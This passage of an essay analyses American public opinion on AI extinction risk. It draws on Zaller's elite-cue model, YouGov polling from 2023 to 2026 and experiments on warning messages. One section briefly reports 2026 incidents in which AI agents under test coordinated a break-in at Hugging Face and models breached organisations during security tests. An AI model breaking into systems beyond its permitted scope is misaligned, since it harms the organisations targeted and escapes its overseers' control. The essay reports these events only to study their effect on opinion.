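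Tests of the model have had mixed results. In *The RAS Model*, Dobrzynska and Blais (2005) applied it to the 1988 Canadian election, which the parties fought over a free trade agreement with the United States. The Conservatives supported the agreement and the two opposition parties opposed it. Researchers had interviewed about 80 voters on each of the campaign's 47 days, 3,609 in all. As the model predicts, politically aware voters were more likely to have received the parties' messages. Among the most aware third, 65% knew where the parties stood, compared with 30% of the least aware third.

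The other results did not support Zaller's theory. He predicted that, among people who had received the messages, the most aware would be best at matching their opinions to their values, but they were not. Voters whose loyalties inclined them against the agreement turned away from it during the campaign, whatever their level of awareness. Their estimated chance of supporting it fell by 66 points at the lowest level of awareness and by 55 at the highest. Dobrzynska and Blais think that when a campaign is this heated, anyone who hears the parties' messages can connect them to their own values.

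Zaller could reply that, in his model, awareness matters less when a message is loud and familiar. Dobrzynska and Blais anticipate this reply and object that researchers can decide how loud or familiar a message was after seeing the results. Likewise, if attentive people turn out to be no more worried about AI than others, a defender of the model can always say that the warnings were so loud that everyone heard them.

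Other critics dispute that the public looks only at who is speaking. In *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate*, John Bullock (2011) ran two experiments in which people read about proposed changes to health care for the poor. He varied both what the policy would do and which party's politicians supported it. When people had a fair amount of information about the policy, its content affected their attitudes at least as much as the party cues did, and the cues did not make them think less about the policy. Bullock adds that people rarely have that much information outside an experiment, so his result may better describe what voters could do than what they usually do.

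Joshua Kertzer and Thomas Zeitzoff (2017) start *A Bottom-Up Theory of Public Opinion about Foreign Policy* from the fact that the public often disagrees with its leaders on foreign policy. They argue that people who know few facts still have principles and also learn from those around them. In five survey experiments, cues from social peers were at least as strong as cues from political elites. In everyday life, peers may get their views from the news, so some apparent peer influence could be indirect elite influence. Even so, the finding suggests that people who never watch the news may still hear warnings from others.

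The largest of these experiments tested one of Zaller's central assumptions, that people resist an argument when their party's leader opposes it. In *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand (2023) showed 4,531 Americans arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues. Some also learned that the leader of their own party, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite view. The leaders' positions influenced people, often more than the arguments did, but the arguments were about as persuasive to people who knew their leader disagreed as to those who didn't.

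Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an argument raises support for a policy by 4 points and a leader's opposition lowers it by 6. If people stop listening to arguments once they know their leader's position, the two together should lower support by nearly 6 points. If people weigh the two separately, support should fall by about 2. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand's results were closer to the second pattern. Everyone in a survey experiment receives the message, while in ordinary life many people would miss it, so the experiment tests only the half of Zaller's model about whether people accept the messages they receive. It still makes it doubtful that party loyalty leads people to resist opposing arguments as strongly as he assumed.

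### A new issue with no party line

In the spring of 2023, scientists and company heads were warning about AI, and neither party had a settled position. In such a case, Zaller's model predicts that supporters of both parties will accept the warnings about equally often, since they have no cue from their party to reject them. It also predicts that concern will rise most among people who follow the news. These people could still be no more worried than others at any given moment, because they may have started out less worried. Graduates, for instance, were much less worried than other Americans in 2015.

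The rise should also be small. Suppose that 40% of the public receive a warning, that half of those accept it, and that half of the public were not already concerned. Concern would then go up by

0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10 points

and these are generous assumptions for a letter from scientists. Nixon needed a television address and the support of nearly every commentator to move the whole public by about that much. Many Americans already favoured price controls, which left fewer to persuade, but it is hard to see how a non-profit's open letter could have done much better. If a warning added only a few points, most of the 46% who were concerned on 3 April 2023 must have got there some other way. Repeated warnings could add up to more, as long as new people kept receiving them. Without repetition, concern should drift back as other subjects crowd out AI.

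Once party leaders take opposing sides, their most attentive supporters should divide first and the rest later or not at all. Zaller no longer thinks experts usually start such a split. In 1992 he described an imaginary country, Purple Land, where science-minded experts supplied the ideas that the parties then spread. He now gives that role mainly to activists, interest groups and ambitious politicians who fight for a place inside a party. Doctors, feminists and religious conservatives all helped put abortion on the agenda, but it became a party issue when activists won control of nominations. An issue raised by computer scientists could stay outside party politics for years if no such group adopts it.

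His critics would expect warnings to work differently. If arguments persuade people regardless of party, a scientist's reasons should matter as well as his reputation, and those reasons should still have some effect after politicians take sides. If peers matter as much as leaders, concern could spread through workplaces and families to people who never saw the original warning, and the views of people who follow the news would not necessarily have changed the most.

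The warnings of 2023 varied widely in how much argument they contained. The CAIS statement gives no reasons, so it could persuade people only through its signatories' names and the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton explained in interviews why he had changed his mind. Researchers can test the influence of names and reasons separately by showing some people only the names and others only the reasons.

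## Did concern rise and fall with the warnings in the news?

If people were following leaders and the news, their concern should have risen and fallen with the warnings. Testing this requires asking the same question repeatedly in the same words, and hardly any pollsters did that in the spring of 2023. But until 2026 YouGov kept asking its question about AI causing the end of the human race, and its results are the best record of how concern changed.

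### Spring 2023

Concern stood at 46% in both of YouGov's April polls, so it didn't visibly fade in the week or so between them. The next reading came on 20 November, after all the year's main warnings. If concern jumped in June and dropped back by the autumn, YouGov's figures would not show it.

Other pollsters asked different questions in those months. YouGov, Rethink Priorities and the AI Policy Institute all asked about the CAIS statement, which was published on 30 May, so there are no earlier results to compare with theirs. Ipsos polled people for Reuters in the two weeks after Hinton's announcement, but its question had no earlier result to compare with either.

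Rethink Priorities polled in mid-April and again in early June, before and after Hinton's departure, Altman's testimony and the CAIS statement. But between the polls it changed its extinction question from a verbal scale to a percentage, so comparing the results can't show whether people became more worried.

Pew did repeat its question about AI in daily life, and the 14-point rise in general concern between December 2022 and the summer of 2023 is far too large to be chance. But ChatGPT spread and GPT-4 was released in the same months as the warnings, and the question wasn't about extinction.

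It would also help to know how many news stories each month mentioned AI and human extinction together. A count of all AI stories would be too broad, because it would include product launches, share prices and students cheating on essays. Polls that ask people how much they have heard about AI are only a rough substitute. The share who told YouGov they had heard a lot about AI rose between April 2022 and April 2023, which shows that AI was getting much more attention, but some of that attention was favourable.

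None of the pollsters seems to have interviewed the same people about extinction before and after the warnings of 2023. Doing so would have shown whether the people who followed the news moved most, and it would have made small changes easier to detect. Suppose a pollster draws two separate random samples of 600 people and about 40% of each are concerned. The margin of error for the difference is

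1.96 × √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 600) ≈ 5.5 points

If the pollster instead interviews the same 600 people twice, and their answers in the two interviews have a correlation of 0.6 (an invented but plausible figure), the margin of error is multiplied by √(1 − 0.6), which reduces it to about 3.5 points. If a warning raised concern by four points, the increase would show up in these repeat interviews but probably not in a comparison of two separate samples.

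Researchers have since used this design for other questions about AI. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,320 people in June and July 2026, 1,241 of whom had also answered in February and March. It asked about matters such as AI's likely impact on the country over ten years. Pew could in principle do the same, since its American Trends Panel is a standing group of people it surveys repeatedly. The AI questions in Pew Research Center (2026) were asked in the panel's 195th wave.

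### YouGov's question, 2023 to 2026

The table shows seven of YouGov's national results for extinction concern between April 2023 and April 2026. It leaves out the second poll of April 2023, which also found 46%. The dates and sample size for the late 2024 poll come from Nanji's article about it on the website MarketingProfs. The last column shows how much the result could easily have changed since the previous poll by chance alone.

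| Fieldwork | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned | Change in points | Change within reach of chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% | | |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% | −3 | 3.1 |
| 14–18 March 2024 | 1,073 | 39% | −4 | 5.0 |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% | −3 | 5.5 |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 | 37% | +1 | 5.4 |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% | +6 | 5.5 |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% | +2 | 5.5 |

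Concern fell by ten points in the 20 months after the pause letter, then recovered almost completely by April 2026. The share who were very concerned also fell, from 19% in April 2023 to 14% in March 2025, then rose to 18% in April 2026.

To judge whether the fall from 46% to 36% could be chance, we need to allow for weighting, which makes a sample less precise than its size suggests. If the weights have an average of one and a standard deviation of s, a sample of n people is worth about

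n / (1 + s²)

people in a simple random sample. YouGov (2025) gives s as 0.921 for its poll of March 2025, so its 1,132 respondents were worth 1,132 / 1.85, or about 612. The usual formula then gives a margin of 4.0 points, which matches the "±4%" that YouGov published.

If the weights were similar in the other polls, the 20,810 people of April 2023 were worth about 11,250 and the 1,110 of late 2024 about 600. The margin for the difference between the two results is

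1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 / 11,250 + 0.36 × 0.64 / 600) ≈ 4.0 points

The 10-point fall is two and a half times the margin of error, so it's very unlikely to be due to chance. The true fall was probably between 6 and 14 points. Comparing late 2024 with the smaller poll of April 2023 gives a margin of about 6 points, but the fall is still larger than that.

The changes from one poll to the next are much less certain. Only the rise between March and June 2025 was bigger than chance could easily produce, and only by half a point. With six changes, there is roughly a one in four chance that at least one would pass that threshold by luck. But concern stayed high in the following poll, and the rise from 37% in March 2025 to 45% in April 2026 is well outside the margin of 5.4 points. The polls therefore support a fall and a recovery, but they can't show in which month either began.

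These calculations treat YouGov's opt-in panel as a random sample, which is a less serious mistake when estimating a change than when estimating a level. If panel members are always, say, five points more worried than the country, the five points cancel when we subtract one poll from another. The bias does not cancel if the panel's members changed over the three years.

### Changes in the samples and the questionnaire

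YouGov changed some details of its polling, but the changes probably don't matter much. The polls of 3 April and November 2023 covered adults, while most later ones covered adult citizens. From 2025 it weighted by how people had voted in 2024 as well as in 2020, and it updated its target for the party balance from 33% Democratic and 31% Republican to 31% Democratic and 32% or 33% Republican. Even if Democrats were 15 points more concerned than Republicans, moving two points of the sample from one party to the other would change the total by only 0.3 points.

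The order of the questions changed more. On 3 April 2023, people answered the extinction question just after reading the pause letter's warning. In March 2025, it was the tenth of the published questions. By then people had rated their concern about fifteen possible harms, from deepfakes to dangerous weapons, and had said whether they or anyone they knew had lost a job to AI. YouGov (2026) put it thirtieth and last in the April 2026 poll, after questions about conscious machines and about chatbots that encourage people to harm themselves. Just before it, people said whether they trusted military leaders or AI systems more to decide on the use of deadly force.

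Asking about a long list of harms first should make people more worried about extinction, if it has any effect. Concern was nine points lower in March 2025 than in April 2023, so the new question order doesn't explain the fall. It could explain some of the recovery, since people who have just thought about AI systems deciding to kill may find it easier to imagine them killing everyone. YouGov reported on the same harms in March and June 2025, so the rise from 37% to 43% between those months is the fairest comparison in the series.

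Another YouGov poll suggests that the wording or order of questions could change the result by a few points. In February 2026, about a month before the April poll, YouGov asked 2,177 citizens how concerned they were that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race. It found that 41% were at least somewhat concerned, compared with 45% for AI in April. The gap could be chance, but since AI is a technology, naming it may have raised the figure, as naming particular causes of extinction did in 2023.

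### The fall

The fall is what we would expect if warnings had raised concern in spring 2023 and people had then heard fewer of them. Concern never went below 36%, which is 78% of the April 2023 level, so at most about a fifth of the original concern had faded by the end of 2024.

The warnings may also have caused some of the other four-fifths, because some people may have heard Hinton in May 2023 and stayed worried. The timing test would miss them, since it can only detect effects that wear off. But Monmouth found in 2015 that 44% were worried about a threat to the human race from AI, so the simpler explanation is that most of the remaining concern predated the warnings.

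YouGov's other questions help to test whether concern about extinction fell because people came to like AI better. In similar questions about the effects of several technologies, 35% of Americans called AI's effects negative in June 2023 and 36% did in March 2024 (YouGov 2024). YouGov instead compared the June 2023 figure with the 42% who expected AI to affect society negatively in a different March 2024 question, which made it appear that Americans grew more pessimistic about AI as they grew less worried about extinction.

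General opinion of AI seems to have stayed level in the first year while concern about extinction fell. This fits the idea that people thought less about extinction as the warnings grew older. It fits less well with the idea that people tried chatbots and decided AI was harmless, since that should have improved their general opinion too.

Over the rest of 2024, however, the share of Americans expecting AI to have negative effects on society fell from 42% in March to 34% in December, a larger drop than in extinction concern over the same months. Americans were briefly becoming more relaxed about AI in general, which is enough to explain the slight decline in extinction concern even if the warnings had not faded.

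People don't seem to have been paying less attention to AI. According to YouGov, 10% said they knew a great deal about it and 36% a fair amount in March 2024, compared with 12% and 40% in December. If any coverage had faded, it would have been coverage of extinction in particular.

In late 2024, concern about extinction was highest among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, at 49% compared with 36% of all respondents. Zaller's model predicts this for people who hear the most warnings. But the group included only about 130 respondents, so the margin of error on the 49% is more than 11 points. They were probably also younger than average. In March 2024, 20% of under-30s said they knew a great deal, compared with 7% of older people, and under-30s had been the most concerned about extinction in April 2023.

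### The recovery

Concern about extinction had mostly recovered by June 2025. YouGov's article on that poll does not link the rise to any warning, and the poll's other results suggest that Americans were becoming more pessimistic about AI in many ways at once. Between March and June, the share who were very concerned about people depending too much on technology rose from 45% to 50%. The shares very concerned about deepfakes, the loss of human creativity and people spending less time together face to face also rose by five points each. Distrust of AI's accuracy rose from 43% to 50%.

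Concern about extinction rose by six points, about as much as the other worries, although a warning about extinction should raise it much more than concern about face-to-face contact. People's views of AI's effect on society also moved much like their concern about extinction.

| Date | Concerned that AI will end the human race | Expect AI's effects on society to be negative |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 39% | 42% |
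| December 2024 | 36% | 34% |
| March 2025 | 37% | 40% |
| June 2025 | 43% | 47% |
| April 2026 | 45% | 46% |

Five pairs of figures can't establish much, and pessimism about society and concern about extinction don't track each other closely. From December 2024 to March 2025, pessimism rose by six points and extinction concern by one. But if concern about extinction largely reflects how people feel about AI overall, as the 2023 polls suggested, then anything that changes that feeling will also change the answers about extinction, whether or not anyone has been talking about it.

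The rise in concern doesn't seem to come from a growing belief that AI will surpass human intelligence. In March 2025, 47% of citizens thought AI was likely to become more intelligent than people and 13% thought it already was. The combined share fell from 60% to 54% by April 2026. The worries that grew most over that year were about a decline in human oversight of decisions (from 47% very concerned to 57%) and about mental health (from 33% to 43%). Concern about jobs did not grow (48% very concerned in 2025 and 45% in 2026).

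By 2 April 2026, concern had recovered to one point below its April 2023 level. The most alarming events of 2026 came later, so they can't have caused this recovery.

### Summer and autumn 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills. AFP reported in August that nearly 700 of them had coordinated the attack. At the end of July, Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during security tests.

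Then, in September, current and former Anthropic employees said that AI could kill everyone, and the company's head, Dario Amodei, wrote in favour of slowing development, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Politico's poll on AI destroying humanity ran from 13 to 15 September, amid this news. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reported that President Trump called such warnings a "hoax".

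In the weeks that followed, 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. Of all Americans, 38% were very concerned and 35% were somewhat concerned. Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

Quinnipiac's 73% shows that concern was widespread in September 2026, but not that it had grown since YouGov's 45% in April. Quinnipiac's "could potentially threaten" is a weaker claim than YouGov's "will cause the end". Quinnipiac's categories also left only 2% without an answer, whereas 18% of YouGov's respondents chose "not sure". Removing the unsure from both polls still leaves a gap of about 20 points (54% against 74%), but different wordings produced similar gaps in 2023. The AI Policy Institute's question about a "threat" had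 already produced 76% in July of that year.

Quinnipiac had asked one of its September questions in March too. In September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, which the university described as little changed. The break-ins and the warnings had therefore made little difference to how people expected AI to affect them personally. That's not surprising, since an attack on a software company hardly affects most people's days. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) had already found in March that 80% were concerned about AI in general, which left little room for that figure to rise.

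YouGov's later polls suggest that concern rose. One from mid-September was headlined *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). On extinction itself, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023, while concern among conservatives had barely changed. If liberals are about a quarter of the public and nobody else changed their mind, that 19-point rise would add about five points to the national total.

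A rise like that could come from the warnings or the break-ins, and the timing doesn't separate their effects. The incidents gave company heads something to warn about, and the warnings drew attention to the incidents. A poll in August with YouGov's usual question would have helped, because by then the break-ins were public but Amodei had not yet called for a slowdown. Even that poll would not have fully separated the effect of events from the effect of elites, because almost nobody saw the agents at work. Americans learned about them from journalists, who relied on what the companies and outside investigators published.

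People reacting to the break-ins would probably worry most about what had happened, which was hacking and AI acting without permission. The evidence on this is mixed. In an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, which used Ipsos's randomly recruited panel, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. These were the largest and smallest shares for any danger that The Pulse of NH reported. There is no earlier result to compare them with, so many people may have expected AI to be good at hacking long before July.

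Americans were less alarmed about AI acting alone than the incidents might suggest. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported a similar result from a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September. Most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but even more worried that people would use the models to harm others.

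## Do people shown a warning become more concerned?

People become more worried right after reading or hearing a warning about AI, though usually not by much. The best evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign who sees a warning. The two groups should otherwise be alike, so a difference in their answers too large to be chance must come from the warning. However, few of these experiments are about extinction, and several measured something other than concern.

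### Support for a pause

YouGov ran the first experiment within weeks of the pause letter, in its second poll of April 2023. YouGov randomly gave each of the 1,000 respondents one of three questions about a six-month pause on "some kinds of AI development". The first version did not mention the letter. The second, which YouGov had used on 3 April, said that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter and quoted its warning. The third added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened enormously beneficial research.

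| April 2023 | What people read before answering | Support | Oppose | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | The letter and its signatories' fears | 69% | 13% | 18% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Nothing about the letter | 57% | 22% | 21% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | The letter and its signatories' fears | 61% | 19% | 20% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | The letter, the fears and the critics | 60% | 20% | 20% |
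| Rethink Priorities, mid-April | "Some" technology leaders for a pause, others against | 51% | 25% | 24% |

Mentioning the letter raised support from 57% to 61%. If the three groups were of equal size, each had about 333 people, and the margin of error for the difference is

1.96 × √((0.57 × 0.43 + 0.61 × 0.39) / 333) ≈ 7.5 points

A four-point gap is well inside that margin, which would widen to about 10 points with weights like those in YouGov's later polls. YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect, but the test could have ruled out only a large effect. The true effect of mentioning the letter could have been 10 points, or slightly below zero. To detect a real four-point effect four times out of five, a pollster needs roughly 2,400 people in each group. The 3 April poll, with 20,810 respondents, was large enough, but everyone in it read the same question.

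The group that read nothing about the letter during the poll may already have heard of it, since it had been in the news for more than a week. Everyone in the poll had also just answered questions about whether AI would end the human race. The test therefore measured how much a reminder of the letter added to the effects of the news coverage and the earlier questions.

The two April polls used identical wording, but support fell from 69% on 3 April to 61% a week later, twice the difference that mentioning the letter made. The margin of error for that drop is about 5 points, or 7 after allowing for weights, so it probably isn't chance. In the second poll, people had just compared AI with nuclear war and other causes of extinction, which may have made it seem less urgent. The letter was also more recent news on 3 April.

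Elsey and Moss's April poll for Rethink Priorities found the lowest support, at 51%. To try to avoid leading respondents, they wrote that "some" technology leaders had signed, rather than giving the number as more than 1,000, and attributed the opposing view to "other technology leaders", where YouGov had cited only "critics". Their question also had a neutral option, but this can't explain much of the gap, because the share who took no side was only four points higher than in YouGov's version that mentioned critics, while opposition was five points higher. Perhaps people are less likely to back a letter when they learn that the signatories' peers disagree, although the two polls also drew on different pools of volunteers.

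Support for a pause outweighed opposition in every version and, in Elsey and Moss's poll, in every group they examined. Men were about one and a half times as likely as women to be opposed. The oldest adults were the most supportive, although they were the least likely to think extinction from AI at all likely. Evidently, not everyone who supported a pause did so out of concern about extinction, and some may just have liked the idea of AI slowing down.

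### Headlines about catastrophe

The largest experiments on warnings about catastrophe are in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They tested the common complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI is already doing. In 2024 they ran three experiments with 10,800 people from Prolific, the online pool that Rethink Priorities also uses, and they preregistered their hypotheses before collecting any data.

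Participants in three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read only about catastrophe, one only about present harms such as bias, and one only about benefits. A control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

The table shows how much the catastrophe headlines changed people's answers compared with the control group. An asterisk marks effects that remain statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and even if the headlines had no effect, testing that many at the usual 5% threshold would produce three or four false positives on average.

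| Answer | February 2024 (3,000 Americans) | May 2024 (1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons) | June 2024 (4,800 Americans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI could cause catastrophe (1–10) | | | +0.31 |
| AI could cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| AI could cause present harms (1–10) | | | +0.14 |
| Present harms are likely within ten years (1–10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
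| Present harms would have a large impact (1–10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, and Hoes and Gilardi found the same result when they repeated the experiment. Both significant rises come from Americans, since the British participants took part only in May. On the ten-point scale, the June effect was about half as large relative to the scale's length (3% against 6%), and it was not significant after the correction.

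A shift of 0.28 on a five-point scale is hard to picture. Suppose that people's answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 1.2 steps, which is typical for such scales. The share of people above a line drawn in the middle of the scale would then rise by about

0.4 × 0.28 / 1.2 ≈ 9 points

where 0.4 is the height of the bell curve at its centre. By this rough reckoning, five alarming headlines in a row would lift a result like YouGov's 46% to about 55%.

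The answers in this comparison measure concern only loosely. Participants said how likely it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" each outcome. Someone can come to think that AI is capable of causing a catastrophe without becoming more worried about it. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that the question mixed up likelihood and impact, and they asked about each separately in the later experiments.

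When asked about likelihood and impact separately in June, participants rated catastrophes as less likely than present harms but rated the impact of both about the same. This is odd, because someone seriously picturing the end of humanity would be unlikely to give it the same impact rating as biased software. Many participants may have been reporting how bad AI seemed in general, as respondents in the 2023 polls seem to have done.

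The evidence is mostly reassuring on whether catastrophe warnings distract people from AI's present harms. In May the catastrophe headlines lowered people's rating of the impact of present harms by 0.42 points, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. The effect did not reappear in the larger June experiment. The headlines significantly changed opinions of present harms only in February, when they made people think AI more capable of causing them. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human-like, points out that warnings about the future could still divert research money or regulators' attention even if ordinary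 people keep both dangers in mind.

### A sentence or an article

Shorter warnings seem to do less. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* tested single sentences in a nationally representative American survey. Some people read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. Others read what the researchers called the "Pandora's box" frame, that AI would disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 58% among those who read neither sentence, 59% among those who read the hopeful one and 55% among those who read the frightening one. Adding pictures of menacing film robots made no difference on average.

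Longer texts had a larger effect in an American experiment of May 2024 with about 3,000 people. Participants read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits or its risks, or only a definition of AI. They then rated AI's future effect on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life from 1 to 7. The risks article lowered the average rating by 0.80 points, and the benefits article raised it by 0.40. The risks article also slightly increased support for federal regulation (by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale) and slightly reduced trust in science. The benefits article did not change either view.

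The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, which may have inflated these effects. The two article groups ended up with 829 and 877 people, while the control group, which had no article to skip, had 1,330. If people were randomly assigned to the three groups in equal numbers, each article group must have lost more than a third of its members. Those who remained were presumably more patient or more interested than the rest, so they may not be comparable to the control group.

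Neither article was about extinction. The one on risks covered problems such as errors, surveillance and pupils no longer learning to write. The result shows only that a few minutes' reading can change how people feel about AI in general.

### Does it matter who gives the warning?

If people take cues from elites, a warning should work better from some sources than from others. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans that varied the source while keeping the message the same. Some participants read that AI helps the environment (by saving energy in buildings, for example), others read that it harms the environment (by using as much electricity as whole countries), and a control group read nothing. In each group that read a text, half saw it attributed to a scientist and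 half to a news outlet.

What the message said affected people's views far more than who delivered it. On a scale from −100 to 100, the control group's average expectation of AI's effect on the environment was 8.5. The negative text lowered it by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from the news. The positive text raised it by 20 and 21 points, respectively. The messenger made a significant difference to only one of the outcomes that Brodeur and colleagues measured, the wish to own an AI-enabled fridge. With that many outcomes, chance alone could easily produce one such result.

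The experiment also gives some support to the idea that people have one general feeling about AI. Those who read about AI's electricity use became more pessimistic about its effect on humanity, by about 10 points on a 200-point scale. If people do have one general feeling, concern about extinction could rise without a warning about extinction.

This experiment is a limited test of elite cues, though, because "a scientist" and "a news outlet" are both fairly respectable sources with no known political side. Participants had no reason to think that an unnamed scientist did or didn't share their values. A warning from Elon Musk or a party leader might work very differently, and so might one from Geoffrey Hinton, who was persuasive partly because he had left Google. Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, designed a more ambitious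 experiment. Because they saw a potential for the debate to become politicised, they randomly varied both the content and the source of media messages in a representative American survey, and measured support for regulating AI. Their messages dealt with racial bias, jobs and the social effects of language models, not extinction.

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* compared the appeal to expert opinion with other arguments that AI is dangerous, recording how each changed people's estimates of the risk. The appeal to expert opinion was the least effective. The researcher who wrote up the results found this interesting because campaigners constantly use that argument in public. The most effective arguments described ordinary human affairs getting out of hand, for instance because things were moving too fast. With only 500 people spread over at least nine arguments,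 the exact ranking could easily change in a repeat. But the result is some evidence against the idea that the CAIS statement, which gave no reasons, frightened the public.

The appeal to experts may still have an effect that this test would miss. A reader who learns that many scientists are worried may not raise her estimate of the risk, but she may stop thinking of the subject as science fiction and pay attention the next time it comes up.

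### Messages against one another

The Seismic Foundation wants to mobilise the public to demand policies that reduce the risks of AI. To find out which messages would help, it tested 18 of them on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). There were three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

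The researchers used maximum difference scaling. Each participant answered 15 questions, and each question showed four randomly chosen messages, of which the participant picked the most and least compelling. Each of the 18 messages therefore appeared about 3,500 times (1,063 × 15 × 4 / 18). A message gets a positive score if people pick it as most compelling more often than as least compelling, and a score near zero if they pick it equally often as each.

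Messages about jobs and children scored highest and messages about existential risk lowest. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that existential risk scored low because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers nobody has experienced. The test only recorded which messages people preferred, so it can't confirm any of these explanations.

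The method also can't show whether a message made anyone more concerned. Scores are relative, so some theme has to come last, even if all 18 messages alarmed everyone who read them. With only three messages per theme, a theme's score depends heavily on how well the foundation wrote them. One message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, pulled down the average for the mental health theme, which was about zero without it.

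The foundation's aims are a reason for caution, but it isn't obvious that they would bias the result against extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues take extinction seriously, and they recommend talking about jobs and children partly to win policies that would also reduce that risk. They looked for what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, which is closer to salience than to concern. Their result fits the polls in which many people say they are worried about extinction but few put AI among their political priorities.

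### Before and after

Some researchers have asked the same people the same questions before and after a warning, with no control group. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to make the public aware of such risks, showed Americans recruited through Prolific one of seven real news items, with about 50 people for each. On a scale from 0 to 10, average concern about AI as an existential risk rose after every item, with increases ranging from 0.7 points (a Fox News video) to 1.5 (items from CNN and The Economist). People's average estimate of the chance of extinction from AI rose by 4 to 11 percentage points.

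The same participants also answered questions about a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. According to the Existential Risk Observatory, the share who said AI companies should pause rose from 24% before the warning to 39% after it. Support for a government-imposed pause if companies did not stop on their own rose from 22% to 35%. The initial 24% is far below the 57% to 69% that YouGov found in the same month, most likely because the Observatory's participants could also answer "maybe", and 37% did. Much of the support for a pause in April 2023 seems to have been tentative.

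A rise of 15 points after one article or video is several times larger than the effect of the letter in YouGov's test, and the study's design probably explains some of the difference. People who answer a question, watch a video about the danger of AI and then answer the same question again can guess what the researchers hope to find. Some may change their answer to oblige, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate that from a real change of mind. The researchers could have measured this effect with a control group that watched something unrelated.

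They also reported that trusted outlets had more effect. More than 80% of participants had some trust in CNN, CNBC, Time and The Economist, against less than 60% for Fox News, whose items had the least effect. But the outlets also differed in what they published. One of the Fox items was a video about the White House's response to concerns about AI, not an argument that AI may kill everyone. Two articles from Time, which participants presumably trusted equally, had very different effects on the estimated chance of extinction. The article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called for AI development to be shut down, raised it by 11 points, and the other raised it by about 4. With 50 people per item, the margin of error for a comparison between two items is close to 20 points on any yes-or-no question, so small differences between outlets mean little.

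The Observatory's most useful figure for 2023 is the share of participants who named AI, before they were shown anything, when asked for three events that might cause human extinction in the next century. It rose from 6.9% in December 2022 to 12.3% in April 2023, an increase of 78%, not the 178% the researchers reported. ChatGPT, released only weeks before the first survey, and the pause letter could both have contributed to the rise. The samples were small, unweighted and drawn from Prolific, whose users lean educated and liberal, so the percentages don't represent the country. A later update from the Existential Risk Observatory, *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, tentatively attributes a recent jump in awareness to faster progress in AI and a summer of incidents with rogue systems.

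The most recent study of this type surveyed people before and after a public lecture at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience had 13 minutes for questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 people who completed both surveys.

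The audience had chosen to attend a lecture with that title, and they were already concerned before Soares spoke. On average, they estimated a 50.5% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly permanent if companies developed it largely unimpeded. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. In the audience, 93% already agreed with the CAIS statement, compared with about 40% of the Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey.

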